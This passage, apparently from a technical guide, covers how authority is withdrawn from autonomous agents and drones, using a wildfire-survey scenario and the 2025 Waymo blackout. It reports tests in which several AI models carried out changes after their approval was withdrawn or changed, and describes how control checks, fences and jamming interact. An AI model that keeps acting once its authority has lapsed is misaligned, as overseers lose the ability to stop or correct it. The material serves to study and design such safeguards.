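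Such failures occur in real products. Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security advisories for flaws in Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code, all since fixed. In 12, the product did something the approval had never covered. In the other five, the approval still applied after a change, such as an edit to a script that a person had already approved. Thirteen of the 17 concern OpenClaw, so the sample doesn't show how common such failures are.

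He also tested whether AI models would notice a change for themselves. Each of five models worked through 18 tasks, told to make a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. During each task, he withdrew the approval or changed another of the five parts. The table shows how often the models completed the task with an unauthorised effect when the service didn't check.

| Model | No signal | Notice of the change | Status tool available |
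|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |

Fable's totals are smaller because its provider refused some requests. A notice helped every model, but a status tool helped only those that used it. GPT queried the tool after the change in 34 of 36 runs, and Sonnet did so in 12. The first column makes the models look more careless than they were, because in 22 of the 36 runs no tool could have revealed the change. But a drone behind a ridge can't find out about a change either, so better instructions to its flight software can't replace a check.

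The timing of the check matters too. In another test, a program reread the approval and the ticket just before changing the ticket. It stopped all 15 changes whose approval had already ended, but none of the 15 whose approval ended just after the check. In a separate test on three systems, the service checked the justification in the same indivisible operation as the write. It blocked all 12 unauthorised effects and allowed all 12 authorised ones.

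Measures of task success can miss actions taken after approval is withdrawn. Three of the models had to fix software bugs and publish the results, but the test silently withdrew their approval before publication. Without an approval check, all 12 publications went through, and the code passed its tests. With the check, none of the publications went through. In 11 of 12 cases, the agent then followed its instructions and published to a separate staging area that it still had approval to use.

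### What the check costs, and what it can't do at a distance

A service can't check an approval and change a record in a single operation if another service holds the approval. In Santos-Grueiro's solution, the approval service issues a reservation for one exact effect and a short time. The service that holds the record uses up the reservation in the same operation as the write. If the reservation lasts for *τ* and each clock is within *ε* of a common time, the write happens no later than *τ* + 2*ε* after the approval service issued the reservation. He proved this limit with Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs.

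A withdrawal made while a reservation is in force doesn't cancel it, so for a short time an action can still go ahead after permission has been withdrawn. Drone 4's permission works like a reservation that lasts ten minutes and covers many actions. The operator decides at the ground station and the camera is on the drone, so no single operation can cover both. Checking the permission at the camera removes the onboard delay between check and effect, but it can't detect a withdrawal that hasn't reached the drone.

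Compared with a simpler checker that also used reservations, Santos-Grueiro's checking software, CommitGate, added 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds to the typical approval check. It added less than a millisecond on average to an exchange that took 47 to 57 milliseconds. A service that doesn't already use reservations would also have to add the extra messages they require. When agents made 16 simultaneous requests to change the same record, only one could succeed, because the first write changed the version number on which the other 15 relied.

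The evidence is good for the mechanism but limited otherwise. The tasks were synthetic, and the same policy determined both what the protected service blocked and what counted as unauthorised. If that policy omitted a relevant fact, neither the blocking nor the scoring would have accounted for it. The tests of withdrawal during a reservation's lifetime used simulated time steps, and nobody has tested recovery after a failure across several machines.

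### Rebuilding authority from current facts

*Operationalizing Reconstructive Authority* (Fernandez, 2026) proposes checking an agent's authority afresh before each action instead of carrying an earlier approval forward. The system works out which facts the authority depends on, observes them and decides again whether the agent may act. In the paper's example, a bank transfer depends on the account's status, the transfer limit and a risk indicator. Each fact has an uncertainty between 0 and 1, and the system accepts uncertainties up to 0.2.

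If all three facts are acceptable and the risk indicator's uncertainty is 0.1, the transfer goes ahead. If the amount is over the limit, the system denies it. If the risk indicator's uncertainty is 0.35, the system halts, tries to get better information and starts again. Separating denying from halting is useful because a drone with a broken heat sensor needs a new reading, while a drone outside its permitted area needs to leave. CommitGate similarly distinguishes missing evidence from evidence that fails a check.

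Fernandez proves that no action goes ahead unless the system can observe the necessary facts and those facts authorise it. This follows almost directly from how he writes the procedure. He also proves that a halted system eventually reaches a decision, which may be a denial, if the missing facts become observable and stay stable long enough to check. A drone's battery may run out before the system reaches that decision.

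The proofs assume that the list of necessary facts is complete, that the rules are correct, and that the check and the action form one indivisible step. The published pseudocode doesn't ensure that they form one step, because its last test before the action reuses the observation from the start of the cycle and can miss a later change. Fernandez reports no tests. He criticises systems that act whenever the risk seems acceptable, but his own threshold of 0.2 is also a judgement about acceptable risk.

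For drone 4, the result depends on whether "the operator still wants this" is one of the necessary facts. If it is, the drone halts in every outage. If an unexpired permission can stand in for it, the method helps only with facts that the drone can observe, such as heat and position. The method is worth using for those facts, together with an expiry time.

### Confirming that a whole task has stopped

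A long-running task can leave work in many places. A software agent may have started other agents, queued messages, set timers and reserved resources with outside companies. The Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent, two standards for connecting agents with tools and with each other, treat cancellation as a request that the other side tries to carry out. An acknowledgement of the request therefore doesn't show that the work has stopped.

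In *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, a September 2026 preprint, Genliang Zhu and Chu Wang define a root task (the original task that started all the other work) as having ceased when no further action can take effect under its authority and every relevant action that took effect before the stop is on record. An issuer would need to confirm both conditions. A task can meet this definition while some processes are still running, and meeting it doesn't undo earlier actions.

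Each piece of delegated or delayed work has a record that names the authority it is using. Each transfer of work from one system to another has a unique number. To stop the task, the systems involved do the following:

1. A central ledger retires the root task's epoch number, so nobody can issue or delegate more authority under it. In the same step, it fixes the list of systems involved and the list of transfers already sent.
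2. Every system where an action can take effect puts up a fence, which is a rule that refuses all further actions under the retired number.
3. Each system accounts for its remaining work. An item may have ended, lost any means of having an effect, taken effect before the fence went up, or moved to another valid authority.
4. A verifier compares the transfers sent with those that the receivers accepted, rejected or let expire. Each transfer must have exactly one outcome.

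An action can still take effect after the ledger entry if it reaches a system before that system's fence is active. The protocol allows for this but requires a receipt for each such action. Comparing the transfers is necessary because two systems can both correctly report that they have no work left while a message is travelling between them.

Ending one task does not always require stopping work that it shares with another. Suppose drone 6 relays pictures for two surveys, and the operator ends one of them. If either survey's authority is enough for the relay, drone 6 can switch to the other survey's authority and continue. If the relay needs both, it has to stop. Zhu and Wang require an explicit switch, with a receipt, so that nobody can keep cancelled work going by relabelling it.

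The verifier issues a certificate of cessation only if all the evidence is present and consistent. If it finds work that can still have an effect, the result is "not quiescent". If it finds no such work but evidence is missing or conflicting, the result is "indeterminate". A time-out never turns either result into a certificate.

### Why the answer is sometimes "indeterminate"

Suppose the survey task included a request to the mapping company to publish an evacuation map at 16:00, and the company can't list its outstanding jobs, block them or make them expire. At 15:00, the ground station can't tell whether the job is gone or still waiting to run. Its evidence would be the same in either case: an acknowledged cancellation, a cancelled access token and no further messages.

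As with the missed withdrawal behind the ridge, no method that uses only this evidence can distinguish the two worlds. If it ever reports that the task has ceased, it can be wrong in the world where the job is waiting, and if it never does, it misses that the task has ceased in the other world. No such method can therefore be both safe and complete. Zhu and Wang choose safety, which is right when somebody may rely on the certificate to send a helicopter.

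Waiting alone doesn't solve the problem, because the job's delay has no known limit. The company could solve it by providing a complete list of jobs and a way to close them, or by enforcing an expiry time. If it reliably discarded every job at 15:30, the job could not still be waiting after that.

The proof that the verifier never issues a false certificate depends on nine assumptions, including that the list of systems involved is complete and that nothing can bypass their fences. Zhu and Wang tested the protocol in 17 cases on a local test program, without any real outside provider. An action already on its way still took effect in the two cases where the program only sent a cancellation, and in the one where it only retired the epoch number. In the two cases that added a fence, the system refused the same action. It also refused the action after a restart, and when a second process was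 working from old data.

A separately written checker agreed with all 17 results. It also rejected 44 records that the researchers had altered and then given correct new fingerprints. These tests are good evidence that the fence stops a late action in the researchers' software, but they don't show whether real companies can supply the lists, fences and receipts that the certificate requires.

### A drone that has passed on part of its task

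Suppose drone 4 accepts a survey of six blocks on the northern ridge. It may pass on part of the task, but the permission it passes on can't outlast the original. It gives three blocks to drone 5 and then loses all contact. At 15:04 the fire service calls in a helicopter. The drones' clocks may differ from the ground station's by up to two seconds. An action may start up to one second after its permission check and last up to 20 seconds.

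| Time | What happens | What the ground station can know |
|---|---|---|
| 15:00 | The station signs drone 4's permission, which ends at 15:10 | Drone 4 may or may not have received it |
| 15:01 | Drone 4 accepts the task and sends an acknowledgement | Drone 4 has the task and may act until 15:10 |
| 15:02 | Drone 4 gives three blocks to drone 5 | Nothing new, because no report has arrived |
| 15:03 | Drone 4 loses contact before reporting the transfer | Drone 4 may be working, idle or broken |
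| 15:04 | The operator broadcasts a withdrawal | The station will sign no more permissions for this task, but neither drone has confirmed the withdrawal |
| 15:05 | Drone 5 stops and reports the blocks it accepted | Drone 5 has stopped, and drone 4 passed on work before losing contact |
| 15:06 to 15:09 | Drone 4 remains silent | Drone 4 may still be working, and may have passed work to another drone |
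| 15:10 | The permission expires by the station's clock | An action could still start within the next three seconds |
| 15:11 | Drone 4 remains silent | No new action can start under this permission, and any earlier one has ended |
| 15:18 | Drone 4 returns and sends its flight record | What drone 4 did while it was out of contact |

No new action can start after *T* + *e* + *g*, where *T* is the expiry time, *e* is the clock error, and *g* is the longest delay between a check and the start of the action. Here that is 15:10:03. If the longest action lasts *D*, the last action ends by *T* + *e* + *g* + *D*, which is 15:10:23. If a drone then needs two minutes to leave the ridge, the helicopter can arrive after 15:12:23, even if drone 4 never makes contact again.

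The operator can rely on expiry alone only if:

- every route to the motors and cameras passes an enforcement point that checks the time;
- the clock error stays within the stated limit, even if somebody tampers with a clock;
- no drone can pass on a right that lasts beyond 15:10;
- the station uses the latest expiry time of any permission it has signed for the task, including renewals that relays may still be carrying;
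- no outside service holds work that can continue after the permission expires.

If drone 6 were still carrying a renewal valid until 15:13, the calculation would have to start from 15:13. If drone 4 had sent a job to the mapping company, expiry on the drones would not show whether that job had stopped.

At 15:11 it would still be impossible to issue a full certificate of cessation, because nobody has accounted for drone 4's actions between 15:03 and 15:10. The result would be "indeterminate" even though no new action could start. The helicopter pilot needs to know only that the drones have stopped and left, but an investigator also needs the flight record.

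The operator may want drone 7 to finish the survey after the helicopter leaves, which requires a new permission. *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026) includes a test case for this situation. The system must refuse the replacement agent until it has fresh authority, and must keep the earlier agent's commitments visible. If drone 4 had promised pictures of block N2 to a neighbouring crew, the operator would still have to deliver them or tell the crew that they weren't coming.

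## Deciding what the agent does when its permission lapses, and when it may resume

Drone 4's permission includes a fallback behaviour. When the permission lapses, the drone stops photographing and flies home by the eastern route. Choosing the fallback and deciding when the drone may resume work both take some care.

### When doing nothing is safe, and when it isn't

Refusing to act works well if inaction leaves things as they were. Oktenli's June commentary for the Modern War Institute relies on this when it proposes that a weapon system wait for a limited time before a high-stakes action and abort if authorisation doesn't arrive. *The Alignment Flywheel* (Malomgré and Simoens, 2026) applies a similar rule to an AI assistant that drafts messages to hospital patients. Its design blocks a draft if the safety checker is too uncertain about it, or if reviewers have examined too few similar cases.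 The assistant then replies "I don't know" or passes the case to a clinician. In the paper's example, a patient asks whether to keep taking a drug after a possible side effect. That patient still needs an answer, so the refusal is safe only if a clinician picks up the case promptly.

An aircraft has no such neutral state. A fixed-wing drone has to keep moving to stay up, and a multirotor can hover only until its battery runs out. A car can stop, but if it stops in a traffic lane, it blocks the vehicles behind it, including ambulances.

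Software can also do damage by stopping partway through a task. The fire service's office agent might be moving 400 equipment records to a new database, deleting each old record before it writes the new one. If its permission lapses between those two steps and it stops, a record is lost. A single database can prevent this with a transaction, which applies all of a group of changes or none of them. When the changes span two companies' systems, the designer usually has to write an undo step for each one. The agent then needs authority to run the undo steps after its main permission has ended, so the designer must grant that authority in advance and limit it to those steps.

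### A procedure for choosing

The right fallback depends on the action, the platform and the surroundings. For each action, a designer can work through these steps:

1. Work out what happens if the agent freezes at the worst moment of the action.
2. List the alternatives that the platform can carry out without a link. Cross out any that need the thing whose loss may have caused the lapse. A route that relies on satellite navigation is no use to a drone that has lost it.
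3. Cross out any that the surroundings make dangerous, such as a landing in dry grass near the fire.
4. Follow each remaining alternative to its end. Hovering ends with a flat battery, and flying home ends on the ground at base.
5. Choose the one that puts other people at least risk. Consider the equipment and the unfinished work only after that.
6. Reserve what it needs, including battery, landing space and a standing permission in the fixed policy file.
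7. Name a second fallback, and the event that triggers it.

For the wildfire fleet, the results might look like this:

| Situation when the permission lapses | First response | If that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting on the ground | Stay there | None needed |
| Photographing the northern ridge | Turn off the camera and fly home by the eastern route | Land in a clearing chosen before take-off |
| Descending towards the ridge | Stop the descent, climb to the route's height, then fly home | Land in the same clearing |
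| Crossing the helicopter's approach path | Leave by the nearer edge, then fly home | Land as soon as it is clear of the path |
| Relaying messages for other drones | Keep relaying until only the battery reserve is left, then fly home | Land in the nearest clearing |
| Carrying a marker flare | Lock the latch and fly home, avoiding people | Land on bare ground with the latch locked |
| Flying without a satellite position | Climb clear of the ridge and navigate by camera and compass | Descend slowly over ground that looks empty |

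The battery reserve must take priority over the permission. If the flight home takes six minutes and the fire service wants three minutes in reserve, drone 4 must leave when it has nine minutes of battery left, even if its permission is still valid.

That standing permission never lapses, so it should be narrow. The enforcement point should allow drone 4 to fly only along the signed route, towards base, with the camera off. Otherwise faulty flight software could continue the survey under the permission to return.

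A fallback can also go out of date. The operator signed the eastern route at 14:00 and can't change it once the link is down, so the helicopter pilot has to treat that route as occupied until drone 4 lands. If a jammer cuts off the whole fleet, all seven drones' permissions will lapse within a few minutes and they will all head for the same base. Giving each drone its own height for the return flight is a simple way to keep them apart.

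### Lost-link procedures in aviation

Before take-off, civil aviation operators decide what an unmanned aircraft will do if it loses its control link, and they tell the people who need to know. In the United States, crews of larger unmanned aircraft program a lost-link procedure into the flight management system. Air traffic control needs to know the route and height the aircraft will fly, where it will circle while waiting for the link, and where it will end the flight if the link doesn't return. When the link drops, the aircraft can transmit transponder code 7400 to alert controllers that the pilot has lost control of it. Controllers can then keep other traffic away from the planned route.

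The rules for small drones leave more to the pilot. Part 107 of the US federal aviation regulations, which covers drones under 55 pounds, doesn't prescribe a lost-link manoeuvre. The pilot must check before the flight that the control links work, and must make sure that the drone will pose no undue hazard to people, other aircraft or property if control is lost for any reason. European Union product rules for drones in classes C1 to C3 are more specific. They require an untethered drone to have a reliable and predictable way to recover its link or, failing that, to end the flight in a way that reduces the effect on people in the air or on the ground.

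These rules all cover loss of the link, but drone 4 starts its fallback only when its permission ends, up to ten minutes later. Until then it keeps surveying, out of contact. The fire service therefore has to include this delay in the procedure it gives to air traffic control and the helicopter crew, who might otherwise expect the drone to turn for home immediately. A permission can also lapse while the link is working, if the operator chooses not to renew it, and then the operator can still steer the drone home.

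### The minimal-risk condition for automated vehicles

The equivalent for cars is the minimal-risk condition. SAE J3016, the standard that defines the levels of driving automation, describes it as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip can't or shouldn't continue. A level 3 system may rely on a person to take over, but a level 4 system has to reach the minimal-risk condition by itself.

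The definition sets no minimum standard for the stopping place. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, a post for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, Smith writes that he has pushed for four years to add one. He thinks a car belongs in level 4 if it keeps moving safely while it waits for remote help, or reaches a minimal-risk condition, but that a car that just pauses in an active lane where a human driver wouldn't is arguably level 3.

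United Nations Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping, allows a car whose driver doesn't respond to slow to a standstill in its own lane with its hazard lights on. This is reasonable when one driver has fainted and the car would otherwise have nobody in control, but much less so when hundreds of cars might do it in the same city on the same evening.

### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

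That happened to Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, when a fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses, nearly a third of the electricity company's customers in San Francisco (Fortune, 2025). The traffic lights went out across much of the city.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but the software sometimes asks a remote worker to confirm before it proceeds. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of a power outage. The outage also caused a surge of confirmation requests, which led to a backlog. Some cars stood still while they waited, adding to the congestion. The company had introduced the checks as a precaution when its fleet was smaller.

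Waymo later reported to the California Public Utilities Commission that its cars had stopped 1,593 times in the affected area for at least two minutes, each time unable to proceed without outside help. In more than 96 per cent of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself, and staff had to retrieve it in the rest. The cars were evidently able to move in nearly every case, so most of the disruption came from waiting.

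Some accounts report the number of stops as the number of cars. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled. A Waymo spokesperson told The Voice of San Francisco that just over 800 had entered the outage zone between noon and 11 p.m., so many of those cars must have stopped more than once. The authority's count of at least 63 manual retrievals does match the filing, since 63 is just under 4 per cent of 1,593.

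According to the SFCTA, the waiting Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation. The head of the city's emergency department testified that her staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and that one of them spent 53 minutes on hold.

Suspending the service didn't clear the streets immediately. Mass Transit's *CA: Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) reproduces a 5:46 p.m. text from the mayor to Waymo's chief executive, reporting a car in the way of a fire engine. Waymo suspended service at about 5:55. The chief executive later wrote that her teams had cleared the reported locations before 7 p.m., but the mayor heard this only at 8:24. Waymo's incident manager told the hearing that the company hadn't cancelled trips under way because its protocol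 is to get passengers to their destinations.

Accounts of the cause differ. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall about their vehicles' actions* reports that mobile service failed and the cars lost contact with base. It also reports Waymo's explanation that its system was overwhelmed, with the company's director of driving behaviour describing growing numbers of requests and slower responses. Both could be true on different streets. Waymo's explanation is more detailed and amounts to an admission that it had too little capacity, but it still comes from the company. The difference hardly matters for the design of a fallback, because a car that gets no answer needs somewhere to go whether the link is down or the system is overloaded.

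Waymo told the hearing that about 70 remote assistants are available at any time for the whole fleet. *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises*, a Reuters analysis carried by the Cyprus Mail (2026), put the fleet at more than 2,500 cars, which would mean one assistant for about every 36 cars. That can be enough when cars need help one at a time, but in a power cut hundreds need it at once. In the same article, Missy Cummings of George Mason University called for regulators to require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures.

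The wildfire operator could create the same queue by requiring each drone to get confirmation before it flies through smoke. If smoke reached all seven drones at once and each request took a minute to answer, the last drone would wait seven minutes. More staff would shorten the queue, but a limit on the wait is more reliable. A drone that has had no answer after, say, 30 seconds should move to a place where waiting does no harm.

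Waymo's remedy was to give its cars more information about power cuts so that they cross dark junctions more decisively. That reduces the number of requests in the next blackout, but it does little for other hazards, such as flooding. In November 2026, several Waymo cars caused traffic jams because they couldn't get through flooded streets (Ian Carlos Campbell, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck on flooded streets*, Engadget, 2026).

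### Taking away only what has become unsafe

Five days later, Waymo paused its San Francisco service again, this time at 4 a.m., ahead of forecast storms (Barmann, 2026, *Monday Morning Headlines*). Withdrawing permission from a car is much easier when it is in its depot than when it is at a flooded junction. The operator should likewise narrow drone 4's permission before the drone enters a place where every fallback is poor.

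Narrowing a permission can also leave most of the work in place. On 17 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from freeways because of what KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) describes as an imminent hazard. Waymo linked the order to its cars' recent encounters with construction zones on Highway 101. Rules adopted that April had given the DMV the power to impose such restrictions. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* lists limits on fleet size, location, speed and weather among them.

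Used Car News' *State DMV Adopts Autonomous Vehicle Regs* explains that the same rules bar automated vehicles from entering an emergency zone during the incident and require any already inside to leave. A software limit that blocked all driving inside the zone would trap those vehicles, so the enforcement point has to block entry while still allowing exit.

An agent can apply some of these limits to itself. When a condition in its permission fails, or the reading for that condition is missing, the agent loses the actions that depend on it and keeps the others. This differs from reducing authority in steps as time passes without contact, because here a particular event removes a particular permission.

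| Condition that fails | What drone 4 loses | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Working heat sensor | Photographs of the northern ridge | Photographs of burnt ground, relaying, the flight home |
| Live link to the operator | The helicopter's approach path | The ridge, until the permission expires |
| Satellite position | Any work near a boundary | Climbing clear, relaying, a cautious landing |
| Reliable clock | Anything with an end time | Actions that the fixed file always allows |
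| Battery above the reserve | All survey work | The flight home and landing |

Tang, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Gated Agentic Mission-State Governance for Intelligent Industrial Multi-Robot Systems*, do something similar for teams of factory and construction robots. A temporary safety hold prevents risky new assignments until it is resolved. If the system can't find a valid repair, it postpones the affected branch of the work and leaves finished and unrelated tasks alone. If there were smoke over block N2, the system would postpone that block and the drones would carry on with the other five. The proof covers only the conditions the system represents, and assumes the information about them is current or errs on the side of caution. The system leaves collision avoidance to other software.

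The table works only if the conditions fail separately. Many of drone 4's actions need a satellite position, so one receiver fault rules out most of them at once. A designer should check that at least one safe fallback remains if any single condition fails, then do the same for pairs that are likely to fail together, such as the link and satellite reception under jamming.

### Waiting before permission returns

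A condition for permission may fail, recover a moment later, and fail again. If permission changes every time the condition does, the agent keeps switching between two modes. In his August commentary for the Modern War Institute, Oktenli calls this permission flapping. He proposes that a system contract its permissions immediately but recover them deliberately. Thermostats use the same idea, called hysteresis. They switch the heating on at one temperature and off at a slightly higher one so that it doesn't turn on and off too often.

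He suggests three kinds of evidence for recovery: readings that stay good for long enough, agreement from an independent source, or fresh input from the operator. Which combination to require and how long to wait should depend on the mission.

Drone 4 is working in the helicopter's approach path, where it needs a live link. It tests the link at the start of each minute, and the result applies for that minute. From minute 0 to minute 14, the link is bad only in minutes 5, 7 and 9. The table begins at minute 4, just before the first bad minute.

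| Minute | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Link | good | bad | good | bad | good | bad | good | good | good | good | good |
| Permission, restored at once | yes | no | yes | no | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Permission, restored after three good tests in a row | yes | no | no | no | no | no | no | no | yes | yes | yes |

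If permission is restored immediately, it changes six times. Drone 4 leaves the approach path and returns to it three times, and may spend most of each good minute turning round. Requiring three good tests in a row reduces the changes to two, at minutes 5 and 12, but the drone loses four usable minutes (6, 8, 10 and 11).

The price rises steeply on a poor link. If each test succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the average number of tests before *n* succeed in a row is

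(*p*⁻ⁿ − 1)/(1 − *p*)

Getting three successful tests in a row takes 3.7 tests on average when nine in ten succeed, and 14 when only half do. Getting five in a row on the poorer link takes 62 on average, so at one test a minute the drone would wait about an hour.

That formula also shows a weakness in the rule. If the tests really are independent, three good results don't help predict the fourth, and waiting for them only reduces the number of changes. A run of good results is evidence of a more reliable link only if bad minutes come in clusters, which is likely when a ridge or a passing storm causes them. The fire service should check its outage records for such clusters before it chooses *n*.

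An agent can sometimes resume without a waiting period. When drone 4 comes out from behind the ridge and receives a new signed permission with a higher epoch number, it has the operator's current decision, and waiting for three minutes of good radio contact would add nothing to that. It can resume photographing the ridge at once if its other conditions hold. The signature doesn't show that a heat sensor has recovered from a fault, so the sensor still has to pass its own test.

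Oktenli would also tie a recovered permission to the evidence used to grant it. If the sensor data, the model version, the navigation solution or the policy changes before the agent acts, the earlier approval no longer counts. Suppose drone 4 regains access to the approach path at minute 12, and its navigation switches from satellites to the camera at 12:30. The three good link tests are still valid, but the approval also relied on a satellite position the drone no longer has. The enforcement point should withdraw access until the camera-based position passes its own checks.

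The commentary argues for these rules without testing them. Its case against switching back and forth is easy to accept on engineering grounds, but it gives no evidence for any particular waiting time.

### If somebody jams the radio

A jammer can already halt the fleet by blocking renewals, and one objection to narrowing permissions whenever the link fails is that it makes this even easier. Oktenli replies that leaving the permissions unchanged wouldn't defeat the jamming and would only let weapons act on poor information. He would instead choose, before the mission, a useful minimum of actions that stay permitted without the link. A weapon might lose permission to engage but still navigate, observe, track a target, relay data or return to a designated area. Some kinds of target could remain eligible for engagement if several independent onboard sensors agreed.

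For the wildfire fleet, a reasonable minimum would be to photograph burnt ground that is closed to other aircraft, relay messages and fly home. This is much better than seven drones hovering until their batteries run out, but it still gives the adversary most of what they wanted if they jammed communications to stop the survey of the northern ridge.

Slow recovery also lets a jammer achieve more with less interference. Under the three-test rule, somebody who spoils one test in every three can keep drone 4 out of the approach path indefinitely, because it never gets three good results in a row. With immediate restoration, the same interference would keep it out for only one minute in three. Oktenli points out that intermittent interference can be cheaper and harder to locate than continuous jamming. He uses this to argue against restoring permission after a single good reading, since an adversary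 could then time the moments when a weapon may fire. Whether to wait therefore depends on whether acting at the wrong moment is worse than staying out unnecessarily. It is worse for a weapon or a drone near a helicopter, but for a drone photographing burnt ground, the wait mostly helps the jammer.

The minimum creates two more difficulties. It consists of actions that the operator can't withdraw while the link is down, so making it more useful means giving up more control. The predictable route home that protects the helicopter also gives an adversary a good idea of where to find the drones.

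### A protocol that treats tightening and loosening differently

*Governed Caste Reassignment in Heterogeneous Swarms* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, July 2026) proposes a protocol with a similar asymmetry for groups of robots. Each robot has a role, called a caste, that allows a set of actions. A robot with a low battery might move from carrying goods to patrolling. The protocol sorts every change of role into one of three classes.

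| Change | Who must approve it |
|---|---|
| Tightening: the new role's actions are a strict subset of the old role's | A quorum of the other robots |
| Limited loosening: the new role allows more, within bounds the operator has set | The operator, by countersigning |
| Everything else, and any role the operator has reserved | The operator, case by case |

Each quantity, such as payload or battery use, has its own bound on loosening. The protocol measures loosening from a baseline role that only the operator can reset. If the baseline role allows a payload of 1 kilogram and the bound is 2 kilograms, no sequence of changes can raise the allowed payload above 3 kilograms. Measuring from the current role would let a robot go from 1 to 3 kilograms and then from 3 to 5. It would also let a robot drop to a lower role first and have the climb back counted as a small step.

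The protocol avoids calling the operator for every loosening by using an allowance, issued in advance, that shrinks with each one. Small requests go through while the allowance lasts. When it can't cover a request, the operator must sign live and issue a new allowance. This would also discourage repeated switching. If each return to the approach path used one unit and drone 4 had two, it could return at minutes 6 and 8, but its request at minute 10 would go to the operator, who would then find out about the unstable link. The protocol would also need something like the three-test rule, because it doesn't require the evidence for a loosening to stay good for any length of time.

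If the operator is unreachable, the robots can keep loosening their own restrictions within the latest bounds until the allowance expires. The allowance therefore needs to expire as quickly as any other permission for the same actions. Requests that need a live signature wait, and the operator decides beforehand how long they may wait and what happens at the deadline. The safe choice is for the robot to switch to a more restricted role that is known to be harmless.

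Poor links make tightening harder because the protocol requires a quorum of acknowledgements. Among *N* robots, it tolerates *f* = ⌊(*N* − 1)/3⌋ dishonest ones and requires ⌈(*N* + *f* + 1)/2⌉ acknowledgements. For seven drones, it tolerates two dishonest ones and requires five acknowledgements. Drone 4 can't collect five from behind a ridge, so under this rule it couldn't officially move to a safer role. The quorum stops one rogue robot from forging a record of a tightening, but a drone doesn't need anybody's agreement to do less. Its enforcement point should tighten at once and collect the acknowledgements for the record when the link returns.

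Qin and colleagues tested the protocol with real signatures and a simulated network. The median time to tighten was 6.0 milliseconds for 10 robots and 17.7 for 100, compared with 2.1 and 4.8 without the approval and record-keeping. The allowance covered 70 to 72 per cent of requests to loosen. Halving the allowance reduced that share to 40 per cent, and doubling it raised the share to 87. These shares depend on the simulated requests, so operators would have to measure them for a real fleet.

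They also ran 7,500 attempts at each of four attacks, including forging operator signatures and dropping to a lower role first. The protocol blocked every attempt. A simpler version that checked only for the operator's signature stopped the forged signatures but let through every attempt at the other three attacks. Signing each step is therefore not enough if nobody limits the steps' combined effect. In another test, of the shared record, up to 100 separate programs on one computer agreed on a single history even though one sent conflicting versions.

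None of the tests used physical robots or a network that spanned more than one computer. The software also has no separate signed object for the allowance that the operator approves in advance. It attaches the same operator signature to every loosening and only counts the ones that would have needed a live reply, so the tests don't show how a robot out of contact would prove it had that approval.

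Qin and colleagues confirm that their software still accepts replayed records and sensor readings with old timestamps, so a drone whose heat sensor had failed could regain its role with a genuine reading from before the fault. A fleet that adopts the protocol should require recent readings and reject any record it has already used. The protocol controls only which roles the other robots and the operator will recognise, so it can't stop a captured drone from running its own motors.

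## Testing the arrangement, keeping records and meeting legal duties

Before the fire service relies on an expiry time to send a helicopter to the ridge, it should check that drone 4 stops when its permission expires. The tests should cover the clock, radio and camera as well as the software, because the limit depends on all of them. Most tests can run on a bench, using the drone's real electronics and a link that testers can cut, but a few should take place in the air.

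### An acceptance test for the wildfire fleet

Suppose the ground station issues ten-minute permissions and renews them every minute. As before, the clocks may differ by two seconds, an action may start up to one second after its check, and the longest action lasts 20 seconds. Another fleet would need different limits, but testers should always write down its limits before the first run.

| Test | What the testers do | Pass condition |
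|---|---|---|
| Exposure window | Cut the link just after a renewal arrives, then have the operator withdraw the permission | The last action ends within 10 minutes 23 seconds of the operator's decision |
| False lapses | Replay outages from earlier flights | No lapse in an outage shorter than nine minutes, and at most eight lapses a day on average across the fleet |
| Clock faults | Set the clock back, slow it down, reset it to 1970 and send a false satellite time | The exposure limit still holds, the reset ends the permission, and the drone ignores the false time |
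| Late and reordered messages | Deliver the same messages in every order, with repeats and restarts | The drone always ends in the same state and never follows a permission that it knows the issuer has withdrawn |
| Stolen issuer key | Sign permissions with the "stolen" key, then replace it | The fixed limits still hold, and each drone rejects the old key once it has the new list of issuers |
| Lost issuer key | Switch off the ground station and start a spare with its own key | The spare renews all seven permissions within nine minutes |
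| Repeated link failure | Make the link fail and return in short bursts | The drone stays out of the approach path until it has three good link tests in a row |
| Recovery | Restore the link after a lapse, and separately restart the drone during a task | Expired permissions stay expired, and work resumes within a minute of a valid new one |

Testers should measure the exposure window from outside the drone, for example with a light sensor on the camera and a separate clock, because the drone's own log relies on the clock they are testing. They should also run the test once with the expiry check switched off. If that run passes, the measuring equipment is faulty.

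A run of successes gives only limited assurance. If *n* independent runs produce no failures, testers can be 95 per cent confident that the true failure rate is below

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

Testers need 59 clean runs to show that the failure rate is below 5 per cent, and 299 to show that it is below 1 per cent. Repeating an identical run adds little information, so testers should vary the battery level, temperature, processor workload and the moment when they cut the link.

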